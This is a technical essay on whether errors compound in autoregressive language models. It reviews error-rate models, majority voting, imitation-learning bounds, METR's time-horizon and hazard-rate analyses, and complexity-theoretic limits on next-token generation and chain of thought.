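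A version of the formula that needs none of these assumptions makes the crux clearer. Let eₜ be the probability that token t makes a correct final answer impossible, given that one was still possible before it. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

which is close to exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)) when each term is small. Exponential decline follows only if the sum keeps growing in proportion to length. Very few tokens make a correct answer impossible, though. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" in its chain of thought can write "no, that should be 56" on the next line, so the wrong number is not an error in this strict sense. A wrong number in the final answer is, because nothing comes after it.

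### What recovery changes

A small example shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that a model is either on track or off track at each step. When it is on track it slips with probability e = 0.01, and when it is off track it gets back with probability r = 0.2. If pₙ is the probability that it is on track after n steps, then

$$p_{n+1}=(1-e)\,p_n+r\,(1-p_n)$$

For a model that starts on track, the solution is

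$$p_n=\frac{r}{r+e}+\frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

The first term is 0.2/0.21, or 95.2 per cent. The second starts at 4.8 per cent and shrinks by about a fifth with every step, so it is close to zero after 20 steps. At step 1,000 the model is therefore on track about 95 per cent of the time, while LeCun's formula with the same e gives 0.004 per cent.

The two percentages measure different things. Recovery makes most slips harmless, but the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a slip is still 0.004 per cent. Recovery is enough for a mathematician's rough notes or a program that its author can test and fix, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot undo the mistake.

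Suppose also that 2 per cent of slips are permanent. Permanent errors then occur at a rate of about 0.0002 per step, and exponential decline returns, but with a half-life of roughly 3,500 steps instead of 69. So the formula is still useful if e stands for the rate of errors that nobody catches, which may be far below the rate of errors. (The recovery probability of 0.2 is only an illustration. Miranda proposes testing a two-state model of this kind against LeCun's formula, but does not report any measurements.)

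A verifier can help a system recover from errors, and it helps most when it checks often. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token answer with a 1 per cent error rate per token, and a program can detect any error. If the program checks only finished answers, the system needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If it checks every 100 tokens and the system rewrites any stretch that fails, each stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a long output that a verifier could check step by step.

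LeCun has long worked on an alternative, the energy-based model, which gives a whole sequence a single score. Such a model does not have to commit to tokens one by one, but turning its scores into probabilities requires summing over every possible sequence. Miranda points out that Lean already checks whole proofs in a similar way, by accepting or rejecting them. An autoregressive model can write the proof and Lean can check it, so the more useful comparison may be between autoregressive systems with and without a verifier.

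### Voting, and a million steps without an error

Even without a verifier, a system can try each step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent tries and a 1 per cent error rate, the majority is wrong only if at least two tries are wrong:

$$3\times0.01^2\times0.99+0.01^3=0.000298$$

Voting over three tries cuts the error rate to about 0.03 per cent and raises the half-life from 69 steps to about 2,300, using three times the computation. This result depends heavily on the tries failing independently. If one error in ten has a cause that affects all three tries, such as an ambiguous instruction, voting cannot bring the error rate below 0.1 per cent.

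*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D discs takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, but their success rate dropped to zero as more discs were added.

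The researchers' system, MAKER, handled each move in separate calls to a language model, giving the model only the information needed for that move. It collected answers until one led every other by a set margin of k votes. It also discarded answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. MAKER completed the million-step puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models that did no extended reasoning.

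A formula in the study explains why so few votes are enough. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the wrong answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99 and an answer needs a lead of three votes, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, which gives a 34 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. With a lead of four votes, the chance of finishing without an error is 99 per cent. Each extra vote in the required lead makes the feasible task about 99 times longer, so the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

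The experiment is weak evidence on whether language models can plan, because Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into steps in advance and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. The method also requires steps so small that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. But the experiment is a counterexample to the claim about length. Without voting, a model with a 1 per cent error rate per move would have about one chance in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ of finishing.

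### The older version from imitation learning

Errors may also depend on one another in a way that makes long tasks harder. Robotics researchers met this problem well before large language models existed. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver. Once it drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

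In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage. Suppose that the learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert meets, and that each bad step costs at most 1. Over a task of T steps, the learner's expected extra cost is then at most

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. With ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 bad steps in a task of 100 steps. In a task of 1,000 steps it allows all 1,000 to be bad, so it guarantees nothing. On some artificial tasks the number of bad steps does grow with the square of the length, but the theorem does not imply that driving or writing is one of them.

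Later results weaken the case for pessimism. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell had the learner act while an expert labelled the right action in each situation it reached. The bound then grows only in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little further loss. This suggests that the danger comes largely from training only on other people's good behaviour. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on situations it creates itself.

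In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that even plain imitation can do better than the older bound implies when the learner is trained with log loss, as language models are. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the reward for the whole task has a fixed maximum, the number of demonstrations the learner needs does not have to grow with length. The result also assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, and that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert. Human writers do not always continue a text the same way, so this version of the theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary text, but it shows that imitation does not always deteriorate with the square of the length.

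### How error rates change during a long task

Sinha and colleagues measured this in a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning.

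All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If its error rate had stayed at 1 per cent per turn, that chance would have been 86 per cent, so the error rate must have risen. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, although the small ones could already do each step.

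To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, their accuracy at turn 100 fell, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This would be expected of a system trained to continue text, since a text full of wrong sums will probably contain more of them. Scaling up the models did not remove the effect.

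Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the text no longer included the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models had to work out each answer without it. Removing the earlier history also helped models that did not reason at length. This may partly explain why MAKER succeeded, since it started each move with a fresh context.

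Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could do no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected error in every 10,000 additions.

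These experiments count against LeCun's formula both with and without reasoning. Models without reasoning did worse than a constant error rate predicts, because earlier errors made later ones more likely, and reasoning removed that effect. Majority voting brought only marginal gains, which suggests that MAKER's results will not carry over to every task or voting method. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers present their findings as observations about those models, not as permanent properties of transformers.

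*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov et al., 2025) draws on earlier studies to argue that errors are concentrated in the 5 to 10 per cent of tokens that are key decisions, and that the rest are increasingly easy to predict. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are risky and each has a 1 per cent chance of error, the whole answer is correct 61 per cent of the time.

That improvement comes from having fewer errors in total, not from concentration alone. If the average error rate over all 1,000 tokens is still 1 per cent and the errors all fall on the 50 key tokens, each key token must be wrong 20 per cent of the time. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.001 per cent, which is worse than under LeCun's formula. Concentration still has advantages, because the number of key decisions may grow more slowly than the length of the text, and a system that can identify those decisions can focus its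 checks and votes on them.

### METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life

Most real work is very different from adding numbers. METR tests AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. Agents are usually several times faster than the expert on tasks they can complete.

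METR runs each agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A March 2026 note by METR (2026) gives the formula, which for a task of length t is equivalent to

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80 per cent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. This is a constant hazard rate, the same idea as LeCun's constant e with human minutes in place of tokens. The chance of success is then

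$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on a day's work would succeed a quarter of the time on two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks may be chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, h, because success falls to 80 per cent when t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model METR had tested when Ord wrote, had an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough given the noise.

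The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of the time on tasks of twelve hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at twelve hours would be 0.4 per cent. (Ord gives 6.25 per cent, which is the correct figure for six hours.) People may be better at fixing their mistakes, but Ord also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar pattern.

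### Testing the half-life

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the constant-hazard model much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard would have put the 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes.

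METR later revised its tasks and its fitting method. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026, and the table compares them with Ord's prediction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | 80% horizon on METR's curve | Ratio of METR's 80% to 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
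| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

All six ratios are well below 0.32. On METR's curves, agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts, and less often on long ones. For example, at twice its 50 per cent horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 should succeed about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent under a constant hazard. Someone worried about compounding errors would expect the opposite for tasks beyond the horizon.

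But both horizons come from a fitted curve, and the gap between them depends partly on how METR fits it. Until March 2026, a mistake in the fitting procedure made the curves too shallow, which generally lowered the 80 per cent horizons. The curve is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

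Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raises their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80 per cent horizon to its 50 per cent horizon would be 0.30, close to Ord's prediction. The low ratios are still evidence against a constant hazard, but they all come from the same tasks and the same type of curve, so they are much weaker evidence than six separate measurements would be.

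The data are also noisy:

- METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the 95 minutes that a constant hazard predicts.
- In its January 2026 release, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.
- METR's Joel Becker said, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports, that adding or removing a single task might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours, the estimate at the time, to 8 or 20.
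- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking account of people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

Errors in the human completion times can also flatten the curve, because some tasks that METR lists as short actually take a long time. METR's tentative correction would lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by about 20 per cent, which again moves the ratio between them towards 0.32.

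### Whether agents become safer as they go on

A falling hazard would explain the low ratios. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive:

$$S(t)=\exp\left(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right)$$

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so an agent that has lasted an hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and a value of about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, close to several of the ratios in the table.

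Ord accepted this analysis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis, mainly because every model had a κ significantly below 1. Claude Opus 4.5 remained a puzzle because Ord had expected its large gap between the two horizons to come with an unusually low κ, as in people, but its κ was similar to that of other models.

Neither curve can show what happens during a task, however, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45 per cent of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched this result would predict 20 per cent for eight-hour tasks, but the agent succeeds on 36 per cent, nearly all of them from the easier half. The hazard therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within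 every task.

METR found differences of this sort. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures seem to come more from particular things GPT-5 could not do than from chance errors that accumulate with length.

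Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of METR's type with β no greater than 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks in which the hazard rises, so the curve alone can't show which is true. Zhao used repeated runs to distinguish them. If the hazard is constant and the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. The task with the matching chance of success is more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

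By this test, no model in METR's data showed a clearly falling hazard. Comparisons between runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for the five best models in the older set of tasks, and for three of the five models that Zhao could test this way in the newer set. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten best models showed a clear rise.

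Zhao's result is evidence against the idea that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, but it doesn't establish that they become more likely to fail. It depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task resembles a one-hour task, which nobody has verified. An apparent rise in the failure rate could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily at greater lengths. To separate these explanations, researchers need to test agents on the same realistic task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running total.

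The uncertainty matters most for work that demands high reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected in May 2026 that a graph of 50 per cent success does not address reliability. Under a constant hazard, the 99 per cent horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, or roughly four minutes if the 50 per cent horizon were five hours. According to Ord, the 99 per cent horizon is twenty times shorter on Hamilton's curve than on METR's, and the data do not show which curve is right. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

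METR's tasks also give agents plenty of chances to recover from mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them punish a mistake. An agent that breaks a program can usually read the error message and try again, but an agent that sends money to the wrong account may have no second chance. LeCun's formula is a better guide for work where mistakes are hard to undo, and an agent's time horizon on forgiving tasks may greatly overstate how much of that work it can safely do alone.

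## What has been proved about generating text from left to right

LeCun's formula depends on error rates that researchers have to measure, but other arguments against left-to-right generation are theorems. Each theorem applies only to a formally defined kind of program, and most rest on a conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Sceptics often blur these differences when they argue informally. *Towards Formalizing Skepticism of Autoregressive Language Models* (ICML 2026) translates such arguments into the theory of computation to separate proofs from conjectures and intuitions.

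In that theory, a program is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time.

### Writing the product before the factors

The simplest of these theorems is about the factoring example, in which a program without private notes must write a number before its prime factors. Wu (2023), in *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, considered the product of two random primes of the same length, such as 3233, which is 53 × 61.

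A left-to-right program could still pick 53 and 61 privately and work out that their product begins with 3. But if it keeps no notes, it has only the 3 it has written at the next step. Once it has written 3233, it has to recover the factors from that number. If it tries the two-digit primes in order, the twelfth one works. If the primes have 300 digits, there are more than 10²⁹⁷ candidates. There are much faster methods than trying every prime, but nobody has published an efficient one for ordinary computers.

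The proof shows how any program that generates the text correctly could be used to factor numbers. To factor 3233, someone puts that number at the start of the text, as if the program had just written it, and lets the program continue. In the correct distribution, the only possible continuations are 53 and 61, in either order. A program that sampled this distribution efficiently would therefore factor any such number efficiently.

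The same problem affects a generator that is only approximately correct. Arnon and colleagues measure a generator's error as the number of bits by which its log loss over a whole text exceeds that of the best possible predictor. If this excess averages D bits, the generator continues a random product with the correct factors at least 2⁻ᴰ of the time. A generator within 10 bits of the ideal would factor at least one product in 1,024. So if the share of products that efficient programs can factor approaches zero as the primes get longer, an efficient generator's excess loss must grow without limit. The same holds for every one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

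Wu gives more familiar cases in which someone makes a choice before revealing it. In Twenty Questions, a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a program without notes can't remember which object it chose. A teacher who wants a polynomial with whole-number roots chooses the roots first. A mystery writer usually picks the culprit before planting the clues.

This limit applies when the model has to choose a product at random. A model that had memorised 3233 and its factors could satisfy a user who wanted just one example. Failing to learn random choice in training is a separate problem. When Wu asked GPT-4 for a random six-digit number 16 times, 11 of the answers began with 5. A left-to-right program can do this task perfectly by drawing each digit at random, so the order of writing did not cause the skew.

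A hidden scratchpad removes the obstacle. The program writes the primes there first, then writes the product and the primes in its visible output. A string of random bits at the start of the prompt also works, because the program can derive the same primes from it at every step. Wu concluded that the limit was no barrier to human-level AI.

A scratchpad helps much less when the user supplies the number, because the program then has to factor it, which is just as hard for a program that writes in any other order. A scratchpad makes it easy to invent a problem along with its solution, and much of the confusion about these theorems comes from mixing this up with solving a hard problem that someone else supplies.

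### Formulas and their solutions

Wu allowed the program to draw its next token by any efficient random procedure. Language models use a specific one, which computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved limits for models that compute these probabilities efficiently.

They considered texts made up of a logical formula followed by a solution, which assigns true or false to each variable so that the whole formula comes out true. One example is

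$$(A \text{ or not } B \text{ or } C)\ \text{and}\ (A \text{ or not } D)$$

Of the 16 possible assignments, 11 satisfy this formula, and A is true in eight of those. If every solution is equally likely, the probability that the solution begins by making A true is 8/11, or about 0.73. Checking a finished text takes only one pass through the formula. But the probability of the first token after the formula depends on all the solutions, and 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible assignments.

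Even deciding whether such a probability is zero can be hard. Take any formula F, add a new variable Z, and form "not Z, or F". This always has solutions in which Z is false, but it has solutions in which Z is true exactly when F has a solution. A model that gave "Z is true" a nonzero probability only when such solutions exist, and always when they do, could therefore be used to decide whether any formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, and an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently.

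Lin and colleagues also proved that no efficient model can get all the nonzero probabilities right to within a constant factor, however large. So the limitation applies even to language models, which never give a token a probability of exactly zero.

The theorems hold no matter how developers obtain the model's parameters, even with unlimited data and training. Lin and colleagues also let the number of parameters grow polynomially with the length of the text. They assume that satisfiability stays hard even for a program that receives a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. A trained model's parameters are advice of this kind. This assumption is somewhat stronger than the conjecture that P, the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, is smaller than NP. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

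Lin and colleagues concluded that larger autoregressive models are not a panacea and that nobody can guarantee correct reasoning from them. The theorem supports this, but it is much less damaging than it sounds, because under the same assumption no efficient method solves every satisfiability problem, and people don't either. The theorem also concerns worst cases, and Lin and colleagues did not know whether most efficiently checkable sets of texts pose the same difficulty.

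The comparison with other kinds of model is more informative, because it shows what each one gives up.

| Kind of model | Moderate number of parameters | Quick to score a finished text | Quick to generate text | Sets of texts it can produce exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but not all, that a program can check efficiently |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | All that a program can check efficiently |
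| Autoregressive with hidden text | Yes | No | Yes | All sets in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any |

Energy-based models, LeCun's preferred alternative, can thus represent more than plain autoregressive models, but there is no quick way to generate text from them. Lin and colleagues also found in pilot experiments that energy-based models predicted text worse than comparable autoregressive models. A hybrid, which multiplied an autoregressive model's probability for each whole text by a learned correction, improved on the autoregressive model's predictions slightly but consistently on three datasets.

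Developers later adopted one of these options, hidden text, on a large scale. Lin and colleagues proved that hidden text adds power only if the model writes it before the visible text. A model that reasons privately before answering meets this condition, so their limit on plain autoregressive models doesn't apply to it. But nobody can quickly compute how probable its answer was, because many different chains of thought could have led to the same words.

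A system can also get around the limit by using a verifier, a program that checks the model's texts. Assuming only that P and NP differ, *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that for some efficient autoregressive model and some condition that a program can check efficiently, no efficient autoregressive model produces exactly the first model's texts that meet the condition. A system can still produce them by running the first model until a text passes the check. This would take far too long if only one text in 10³⁰ passed, so a verifier extends what a system can write only when the model produces passing texts often enough.

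### How much private memory is worth

To examine how many notes a program needs, Arnon and colleagues studied programs that write one token at a time and can pass k bits of private notes from each step to the next. At every step the program can reread the whole text so far, but it loses any earlier random choices that aren't recorded in the text or the notes.

A transformer without hidden text has no private memory in this sense. It stores many internal vectors for earlier tokens, but it computes all of them from the text, so they contain no private information.

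A program can sometimes use extra computation instead of memory, as in the game Twenty Questions. A player who picks one of 1,024 objects needs 10 bits to remember it. A player with no memory can instead check all 1,024 objects at each question, keep those that fit all the answers so far, pick one of them at random and answer for that object. The object may change at every turn, but the answers have exactly the same distribution as if it had never changed.

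Arnon and colleagues proved that this works in general. Their memoryless program simulates the original one many times from the beginning, keeps the private memories that are consistent with the text so far, and continues from one of them. It needs roughly 2ᵏ times as much computation, multiplied by factors that grow only polynomially with the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. 2ᵏ is about a million for 20 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

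They also proved that any method that estimates the distribution of private memories from random samples needs a number of samples proportional to 2ᵏ. Another method might avoid sampling, so this does not show that every memoryless program needs that much computation.

A few bits of memory therefore add little, but a few hundred may add a great deal, and a scratchpad can easily hold that many. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, each hidden token can hold about 13 bits, so two primes of 300 digits fit in about 150 tokens. The notes must also remain available for as long as the program needs them. If a chat system deletes the hidden reasoning after every turn, as happened in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, a model playing Twenty Questions loses its record of the object it chose after the first answer.

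Arnon and colleagues also give an exact test for which texts a memoryless program can write, building on 2012 work by Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng. It compares how unpredictable a text really is with how unpredictable it looks, token by token, to an efficient observer. If a text gives the number 3233 and then its prime factors, the factors are determined apart from their order, so they contain almost no real uncertainty. If the number is much larger, an observer who cannot factor it would find the factors almost as unpredictable as fresh random primes. An efficient memoryless program can closely approximate a distribution of texts when the gap between real and apparent unpredictability is small, but not when it is large.

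Such gaps exist only because some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses a result of Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin to show that, roughly, if one-way functions did not exist, every distribution that an efficient program can sample would have an efficient autoregressive model. Nearly everyone assumes that one-way functions exist, because modern cryptography depends on them. The barrier therefore relies on the same kind of hardness that makes a good cipher secure. Most essays, programs and proofs don't look like ciphers, although some puzzles and riddles may come close.

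### One forward pass and many

The limits described so far apply to any efficient program, regardless of which network computes each token. Transformers have a further limit because their number of layers is fixed.

A simple game illustrates the limit. A ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups n times. If the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 with 4, 1 with 4, 3 with 5, and 1 with 2, it moves to cup 4, then to cup 1, stays there, and ends under cup 2. Anyone can follow the ball one swap at a time. A transformer that must answer immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers, and probably no choice of parameters would let it do so for every n.

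*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of simple gates, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence. Most theorists believe, though it is unproved, that TC⁰ excludes both the cup game and the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought still place them inside TC⁰.

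The cup game is easy with a chain of thought, because the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from chains of different lengths, measured relative to the length of the input.

| Length of the chain of thought | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
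| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n steps | At most the problems that need very little memory (logarithmic space) |
| About n steps | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup game |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The table follows from comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard simple model of a computer. If TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that a transformer solves with about t tokens of reasoning, then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

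$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t)\subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(t^2+n^2)$$

To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer in which each new token records one step of the machine. When the machine reads a cell of its memory tape, attention finds the token that recorded the last write to that cell. The construction uses idealised attention, a slightly modified form of the network's normalisation step, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The right-hand side doesn't require the idealised attention or the modified normalisation.

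The result establishes what a chain of thought makes possible, but not whether it is practical. A problem with 10,000 tokens of input that needs n² steps would take 100 million tokens of reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves thought that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer would often be impractical. A model with access to a tool can instead write a short program that follows a million swaps in well under a second. The model still has to write the program correctly, but this takes far fewer tokens.

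No length of reasoning is enough for every problem, either. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that allowing a transformer slightly more reasoning steps always lets it solve more problems. For example, some problems can be solved in about n²·⁰² steps but not in about n², where n is the length of the input. The proof needs no unproved conjecture, because it uses a 1965 theorem that ordinary computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Since ordinary computers face the same hierarchy, the result gives no reason to think that transformers in particular have a ceiling.

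A transformer with a polynomial-length chain of thought can solve exactly the problems in P, so if P and NP differ, it will fail to decide satisfiability correctly for some formulas. A long enough chain could try every assignment, but a formula with 300 variables has 2^300 of them, far too many to try in practice.

### What next-token prediction can achieve

The theorem about chains of thought shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved a result about training for linear predictors, which are much simpler than transformers. A linear predictor scores each possible next token by a weighted sum over the earlier ones. Malach showed that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset such that a linear predictor trained on it learns to approximate the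 function.

This is surprising because a linear predictor can't even compute in one step whether exactly one of two bits is 1. It can do so if it first generates two intermediate tokens. The first token is 1 if the first bit is larger than the second, and 0 otherwise. The second token is 1 if the second bit is larger than the first, and 0 otherwise. The answer is 1 if either token is 1. For the bits 1 and 0, the tokens are 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. For 1 and 1, both tokens are 0, so the answer is 0. Each token needs only a sum and a comparison, and computers are built from operations about as simple as these.

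Malach's theorem requires a dataset that spells out the intermediate steps of a computation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, states that the learner needs training data for each of the simple functions that make up the whole. Ordinary text leaves out most of these steps, and for an unsolved problem, nobody can write them down in advance. The theorem shows that the next-token format does not by itself prevent a model from learning any efficient computation, but not where the necessary data should come from.

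*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model trained on ordinary text with a low enough next-token loss will not drift into nonsense over a longer passage. This addresses the argument about compounding errors more directly than the earlier positive results do.

Their argument imagines a checker, a small network that reads k tokens in a row and flags suspicious passages. Suppose it flags the model's continuations more often than the real ones, and that the difference in frequency is α. Then the model could improve by making flagged continuations a little less likely. Cao and Vempala show that this correction lowers the average loss per token by at least

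$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

A slightly larger network can include the checker and make the correction itself. So if developers train a slightly larger network and the loss hardly falls, they can conclude that no such checker can exist, without knowing what it would have looked for. For passages of 100 tokens and a difference of 10 percentage points, this conclusion requires the loss to fall by less than 0.000025.

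For text full of correct arithmetic, the checker could be a program that verifies sums. The theorem then implies that a well-trained model makes few errors that the program would catch, even over many steps. The required network size depends on the length of the passage and the size of the checker, but not on the length of the whole document.

The conditions are demanding, though. The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a given size, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The guarantee covers only the next k tokens after genuine text, not a long document that the model has written on its own. Although the network stays fairly small, its running time can be exponential. In the example with 100 tokens and 10 percentage points, the bound on running time has more than 300,000 digits, before including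 any constants in the exponent.

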